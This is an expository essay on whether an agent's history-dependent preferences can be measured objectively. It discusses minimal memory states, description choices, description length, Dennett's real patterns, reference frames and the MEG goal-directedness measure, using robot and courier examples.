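The experimenter could test a higher limit in the same way. An agent that always favours whichever team has waited longest needs a memory state for each of the 24 possible orders, because any two orders differ on which team in some pair has waited longer. Asking about all six pairs of teams after each of the 24 logs, 40 times each, takes 5,760 decisions and could refute a limit of 23 states.

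If the agent's choices don't depend on the log, the experimenter should also ask it which team had the most recent slot. An agent that can't answer may have failed to read or use the log, in which case its choices are weak evidence about whether it cares about turns.

If the choices depend on the log, the agent may have inferred from the regular bookings that the laboratory has a rota. It may want to follow the laboratory's rules, whatever they are. The experimenter can check this by repeating the test with instructions that say there is no rota. If the agent then treats the four logs alike, the first result reflected what it believed about the rules, and its preference may need no memory of past bookings.

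## Does the degree of history dependence belong to the agent or to the description?

Before the microscope test, the experimenter had to decide what counted as present and what as past. If such decisions determine the result, the number of memory states may depend more on the experimenter's description than on the agent.

There is still a good case that the minimal memory is a real property of the agent. Once the analyst has fixed the base state, the list of events and the preference, the minimal memory is the largest number of groups of equivalent histories at any base state. Two people who count correctly will get the same answer, even if they use different utility scales, programming languages or names for the memory states. Analysts can also use this number to compare preferences without setting a cut-off for which ones are state-based. The courier robot with one flag needs 2 memory states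 and the courier that serves ten people needs 1,024, so the second preference depends more on the past.

Something similar holds for prediction. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions James Crutchfield's technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as its patterns allow. When the review appeared, nobody had proved that this model was unique. This doubt doesn't apply to the minimal memory of a preference, because the groups determine its size.

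But a number can be definite and still depend on a choice of description. A passenger walking towards the back of a moving train is faster than a seated passenger relative to the train, but slower relative to the ground. Comparisons of memory can also reverse when the description changes.

### Choosing the variables

Suppose two robots each have a bell, and the base state records only the robot's position. Robot A wants to ring its bell if and only if the number of steps so far is even. Robot B wants to ring its bell if and only if anyone has ever opened a certain door. Each preference needs two memory states. The analyst could add a clock that shows whether the step count is odd or even, or a log that shows whether anyone has ever opened the door.

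| Base state | Memory states for A | Memory states for B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 2 |
| Position and clock | 1 | 2 |
| Position and door log | 2 | 1 |
| Position, clock and door log | 1 | 1 |

With the clock, B's preference depends more on the past. With the door log, A's does. Neither addition changes what the robots want.

Changing what the state description includes can make the difference between two preferences' memory requirements arbitrarily large. Suppose agent A wants to ring on every 1,024th step, and agent B wants to inspect each of ten rooms only if someone has opened its door. Both preferences need 1,024 memory states. Adding a clock that counts to 1,024 to the state description reduces A's requirement to one and leaves B's unchanged. If the description instead includes a log of all ten doors, B needs only one memory state and A still needs 1,024.

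However, adding a variable with m possible values, which the history determines, can divide the number of memory states a preference needs by at most m. If the preference needs k memory states after the addition, each original base state had at most k groups for each value of the variable, so the preference needed at most m × k memory states before. A variable with two values can therefore at most halve the number. If one preference needs 2 memory states and another needs 1,024, adding a variable can reverse their order only if the variable has at least 1,024 values. A small change to the base state may remove a difference between 2 and 3 memory states, but not a much larger difference.

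The number of memory states a preference needs also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose a robot wants to ring continuously during every other minute. It needs two memory states with one-minute steps but four with half-minute steps, because it then also has to track which half of the minute it is in. The door preference needs two with either step length.

If an analyst tried to avoid these choices by putting everything physically present into the base state, nearly every preference would pass, because past events leave traces. An opened door leaves scratches and disturbed dust, just as the trip leaves Ngo's traveller with a sunburn. A better option is to include only what the agent's sensors currently show. But fitting robot A with a clock would still lower its number without changing what it wants, so the number would describe the robot together with its sensors.

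### Choosing the kind of machine

Suppose a robot wants to ring its bell exactly when the tenth most recent event was a request. A deterministic machine, which is always in one definite state, has to record whether each of the last ten events was a request, so it needs 2^10 = 1,024 states.

A nondeterministic machine needs only 11 states: a waiting state, in which it can always stay, and ten counting states. At each request, it can also move to the first counting state, as a guess that this request will be the tenth event from the end. Each later event moves it one counting state further. It answers yes if some sequence of guesses puts it in the tenth counting state when the history ends.

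Nondeterministic machines also need far fewer states than deterministic ones for preferences with no pattern. Kjos-Hanssen and colleagues, improving a construction by Hermann Gruber and Markus Holzer, prove that a nondeterministic machine with fewer than 2 × √(2^n) states can recognize any set of histories made up of exactly n events with two possible outcomes each. For twenty events, that is fewer than 2,048 states. By the counting argument used earlier for automata, a deterministic machine needs more than 50,000 states for almost every such set.

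However, the definition of a state-based preference supports counting the states of the deterministic machine. Such a preference has to depend on the past through a single present state, and a nondeterministic machine doesn't provide one. After ten requests in a row, the nondeterministic machine above could be in any of its 11 states. A robot that used it as memory would have to track which of the ten counting states were possible, and there are 1,024 combinations of those. The machine's small size is evidence only that the preference has a short description.

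### Choosing the programming language

Description length depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. Let K_A(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in language A, and K_B(x) the same for language B. If both languages can express every computable procedure, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, with length c. The interpreter followed by the shortest B program for x is an A program for x, so the shortest A program for x is at most c longer than the shortest B program for x. The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x. An interpreter for A written in B gives the same result in the other direction, with its own constant.

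If the descriptions of two preferences differ in length by more than the sum of the two constants, both languages rank them in the same order of complexity. Suppose each interpreter takes 5,000 bits. A haphazard machine with 1,024 states takes roughly 196,000 bits to describe, so it is more complex than a 300-bit courier rule in both languages. But the theorem does not guarantee that a 300-bit rule will stay simpler than a 400-bit rule in the other language, and most preferences people would call simple are about this short. Kosoy's definition of goal-directedness, which also relies on counting bits, has the same weakness for simple agents.

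Someone can even design a language to favour a particular preference. In the new language, the program "0" outputs that preference, and every other program is a "1" followed by a program in the old language. The favoured preference has a one-bit description, and every other description is at most one bit longer than before. Conversely, Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that if a hypothesis is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex. He concludes that description length does not objectively measure the simplicity of a single hypothesis.

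The choice of language can change which preferences have short descriptions, but in any language only a small minority can have them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates why in *Real Patterns* (1991), using black-and-white images of 900 dots. A general system needs a different name for each of the 2^900 possible images, so the longest names need as many bits as a list of the dots, even though calling one image "F" looks much shorter.

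An analyst might allow only languages that people would use anyway. This excludes the one-bit trick, but interpreters between ordinary languages can still be longer than the rules the analyst wants to compare.

Counting memory states avoids the problem, since the count doesn't depend on a programming language. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are written down. The choice of language matters only when someone redescribes the cases that the hypotheses are about. For minimal memory, that would mean redescribing the base states and events.

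### Allowing small errors

The courier that keeps an unlimited count of the cups it owes needs infinitely many memory states. Suppose all requests lapse at the end of each morning, and the number of pending requests goes above 1 on half of all mornings, above 2 on a quarter, above 3 on an eighth, and so on. A machine that counts only to 7 has 8 states and makes mistakes on at most one morning in 128. So 8 states are enough if the analyst tolerates errors on 1% of mornings, and 21 are enough if the analyst tolerates errors on one morning in a million.

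These numbers depend on how busy the office is. If the count goes above 10 on half of all mornings, above 20 on a quarter and so on, the same 1% tolerance may require as many as 71 states, although the preference hasn't changed. (The approximation based on discounting also replaced an infinite memory with a finite one, but an enormous one.)

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, grouped histories into states without requiring the groups to behave like an ordinary state-based process. When agents discount the future and an approximate solution is good enough, a single upper bound on the number of states holds for all reinforcement learning problems, however they depend on history. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the bound depends only on the number of actions, the discount factor and the permitted loss.

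Roughly, two histories can share a group if each action is worth about the same after both. If the analyst sorts values into 100 bands, two actions give at most 100^2 = 10,000 groups, and ten actions give at most 100^10. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this exponential growth as a drawback and improves the bound by replacing each choice among many actions with a series of choices between two. So even redescribing the actions can change how many states are enough.

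An agent can't always use Hutter's groups as its memory, because the present group and the next event may not determine the next group. The agent might need its whole history to work out which group it is in. The bound limits how many distinctions an agent must act on to do nearly as well as possible, but not how much memory it needs to make those distinctions.

### Where could a cut-off go?

After settling all these choices, an analyst might call a preference state-based if it needs fewer than some threshold number of memory states, and history-based otherwise. Two thresholds have a clear rationale.

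One place to draw the line is between one memory state and two. This matches the original definition of a state-based preference, which allows no added memory. But adding one yes/no variable to the base state can move a preference across this line, as the clock and the door log did.

The other line is between finite and infinite memory, and it depends much less on the base state. No variable with finitely many values can turn an infinite memory requirement into a finite one, by the same reasoning as for the clock and the door log. But in practice nearly every preference needs only finite memory, and so do many of the others if a small error is allowed.

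The definition gives no reason to draw another line between these two, such as between ten memory states and eleven, but a fact about agents might. If researchers measured many agents and found that each needed either fewer than ten memory states or more than a million, a line in that gap would mark a real division. Nobody has the measurements to show whether such a gap exists.

For most purposes, a graded measure doesn't need a cutoff, just as people can compare heights without agreeing who is tall. Ngo's traveller pays $150 to go round three cities and end where she began. Suppose she could have stayed put at each stage, and cares only about her money and the enlarged state she ends up in. With one memory state, a single lap shows that her choices are inconsistent. With k memory states, she might want to return to San Francisco with a different memory each time, but within k laps she must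 come back to an enlarged state she has already been in, having paid at least $150 for nothing. If she has ten memory states, an observer may have to watch her spend $1,500 before the inconsistency shows, and with eleven, $1,650. Each extra memory state weakens the argument from inconsistency only slightly.

A test needs a limit on the number of memory states set in advance, as explained earlier, but that limit can be a convention. If the test shows that three memory states are too few, researchers can report that the preference needs at least four without deciding whether four is a lot.

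### Patterns that compress the data

Dennett's work offers a position between treating memory states as facts about the agent and treating them as a convenient fiction. He asks whether beliefs are real, and starts with simpler patterns. A program printed six images, each with ten rows of ninety dots in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, and added a different arrangement of random errors to each. In one image the bars are almost perfect, and in another the errors hide them completely.

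A complete list of the dots takes 900 bits. For the clearest image, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is much shorter. If nine dots are wrong, listing them takes about 90 bits. The worst image has so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

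On Dennett's view, a machine describes a real pattern in an agent's choices if specifying the machine and its exceptions takes fewer bits than listing the choices. Suppose a courier makes 100 yes/no choices, which take 100 bits to list. A two-state machine that takes 30 bits and gets three choices wrong needs about 7 more bits for each exception, for a total of about 51. A four-state machine that takes 60 bits and gets every choice right is also shorter than the list. Both patterns are real, so one analyst can report two memory states with some noise, another can report four, and neither is mistaken. Dennett adds that whether we care about the exceptions depends on our interests.

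This criterion also provides a reply to an analyst who calls a forty-state machine small after seeing 100 answers. By Ishigami and Tani's count for machines that read two kinds of event, picking out one machine takes about 96 bits if it has 15 states, 104 if it has 16 and 312 if it has forty. A forty-state machine therefore compresses 100 answers only if it has some regular structure, like the flags of the courier that serves ten people. With 1,000 answers, the limit for machines without such structure rises from 15 states to about 108. The limit depends on how much data the analyst has, so although it isn't arbitrary, it can't be a property of the agent.

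McAllister also attributes to Dennett a second criterion for real patterns, *projectability*, meaning that a pattern should extend to new cases. A machine that fits the first 100 choices but fails on the next 100 would not meet this criterion.

Dennett's criterion applies to data that someone has already recorded. He points out that people can no longer see the bars if the dots are rewritten as a string of digits in groups of four, and that creatures with other senses might see patterns that humans miss. In both cases the pattern is still in the data. But if an analyst's record leaves out every opening of the door, no way of compressing it will recover robot B's preference.

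### What learning theory justifies

Even if a small memory compresses the data, analysts need a further argument for preferring small memories. Sterkenburg examines how far statistical learning theory supports this preference. The simplicity that the theory supports is a property of a whole class of hypotheses, such as all machines with at most ten states, and he measures it by VC dimension.

The theory guarantees only that, with enough randomly drawn data, the best-fitting hypothesis will probably be almost as accurate as the best one in its class. The amount of data required grows with the VC dimension. Going by Ishigami and Tani's upper limits on that dimension, learning machines with up to a thousand states could take about 200 times as much data as learning machines with up to ten.

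That is a reason to use a small class if the analyst's prior knowledge allows it, but it is not evidence that agents have small memories. If the agent needs 1,024 memory states, the best machine with ten may be a poor model of it, and more data won't fix that. Sterkenburg calls the justification *model-relative* because it takes the analyst's starting assumptions for granted. Every class does badly in some situations where another class does well. Without the check from prior knowledge, the advice would be to choose a class with only one hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of zero and leaves nothing to learn.

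An analyst who doesn't know which limit to choose can make the trade-off with Vapnik's *structural risk minimization*. The analyst ranks several classes in advance, then adds to each hypothesis's error on the data a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class. Suppose the best one-state machine gets 30% of choices wrong, the best two-state machine 4% and the best ten-state machine 3%. If the penalties are 5, 6 and 15 percentage points, the totals are 35, 10 and 18, so the method selects the two-state machine. With more data the penalties shrink, and the method might select the ten-state machine instead. The selected limit is reasonable for prediction, but it too depends on the amount of data.

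### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on a *reference frame*. They require an agent to have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice, and that the four choices together form the frame.

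The condition about goals raises the problem this discussion began with. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such goals, an observer needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple reward functions. Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame. A limit on memory states would be another such principle.

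Their point about boundaries affects the count of memory states. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a stick that might count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Suppose a courier robot writes each request on a whiteboard and wipes it off after the delivery. If the whiteboard belongs to the surroundings, the base state already records every pending request, and the preference needs no added memory. If the whiteboard belongs to the robot, an analyst who describes only the surroundings has to add a flag for each person.

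*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) takes a similar view of an agent's norms and beliefs. An observer attributes them to a system, and another observer might attribute different ones, but how the system and its environment change over time is physical and, in principle, testable.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their examples show that different frames can lead to different conclusions, but not that all frames are equally good. They themselves suggest that frames could be chosen by how well they predict or explain, building on Dennett's idea of treating something as an agent when doing so is useful.

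Frames that give different numbers of memory states can also make the same predictions about everything the agent will do. Robot A needs one memory state if the base state includes the clock and two if it doesn't. Both descriptions predict the same ringing because both track whether the step count is odd or even, one in the base state and the other in the added memory. The distinctions that the robot's preference makes between histories belong to the robot, but the description determines how many of them count as memory and how many as part of the present.

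### Stating the variables openly

A measure can make this dependence explicit by requiring the analyst to state the variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues some utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

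In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of models, from mice that always reach the cheese to mice that always avoid it.
2. Choose the model that best predicts the actual mouse. Here it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
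3. Take the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the mouse does, which is −0.50, and subtract the same average for random guessing, −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

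If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they choose a set of target variables, and the score is the highest that any utility function of those variables can achieve. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on this choice. If the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the twitching robot maximizes a utility function. Leaving out the actions avoids this unless the remaining variables reveal them, as the position of a robot's arm may. If the targets leave out what the system cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides.

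An analyst could adapt MEG to measure history dependence by calculating it with and without a record of the past among the targets. Suppose a courier with a cup delivers it exactly when a request is pending, which is true on 80% of mornings. If utility can depend only on whether the cup arrives, the best model predicts a delivery with probability 0.8 every morning and scores 0.19. If utility can also depend on a flag that records the pending request, the best model predicts every choice correctly and scores 0.69. The difference of 0.50 measures how much the record of the past adds, and the analyst doesn't need to choose a cut-off. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that follow instructions: MEG fully captures their goal-directedness only if the targets include the instruction.

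This difference depends on how often the flag matters. If requests were pending on only 1% of mornings, the difference would fall to about 0.06, although the preference would still need two memory states. MEG and minimal memory therefore measure different things, and an analyst could usefully report both.

MacDermott and colleagues have tried MEG only on small problems. In a 4-by-10 grid, the score fell as they made a policy more random. When they enlarged the goal area, the score for the true reward fell, because more policies could reach the goal by chance. But the best score over all utility functions of the state stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares were its goal. A high score can therefore point to a narrower goal than the one the agent was trained to pursue.

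Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score is objective, because it reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system. That seems right, but observers can still check the fit. Two observers who choose the same variables and know the same policy and environment will calculate the same score.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. They ask how an observer can tell whether someone wants to win a tennis match or to win it within a certain number of minutes. The same problem arises when the extra condition is about the past. For example, the courier may want to serve people who have asked, or anyone at a desk. If asking and being at a desk always coincide in the environment where the observer measures MEG, the score can't distinguish these goals.
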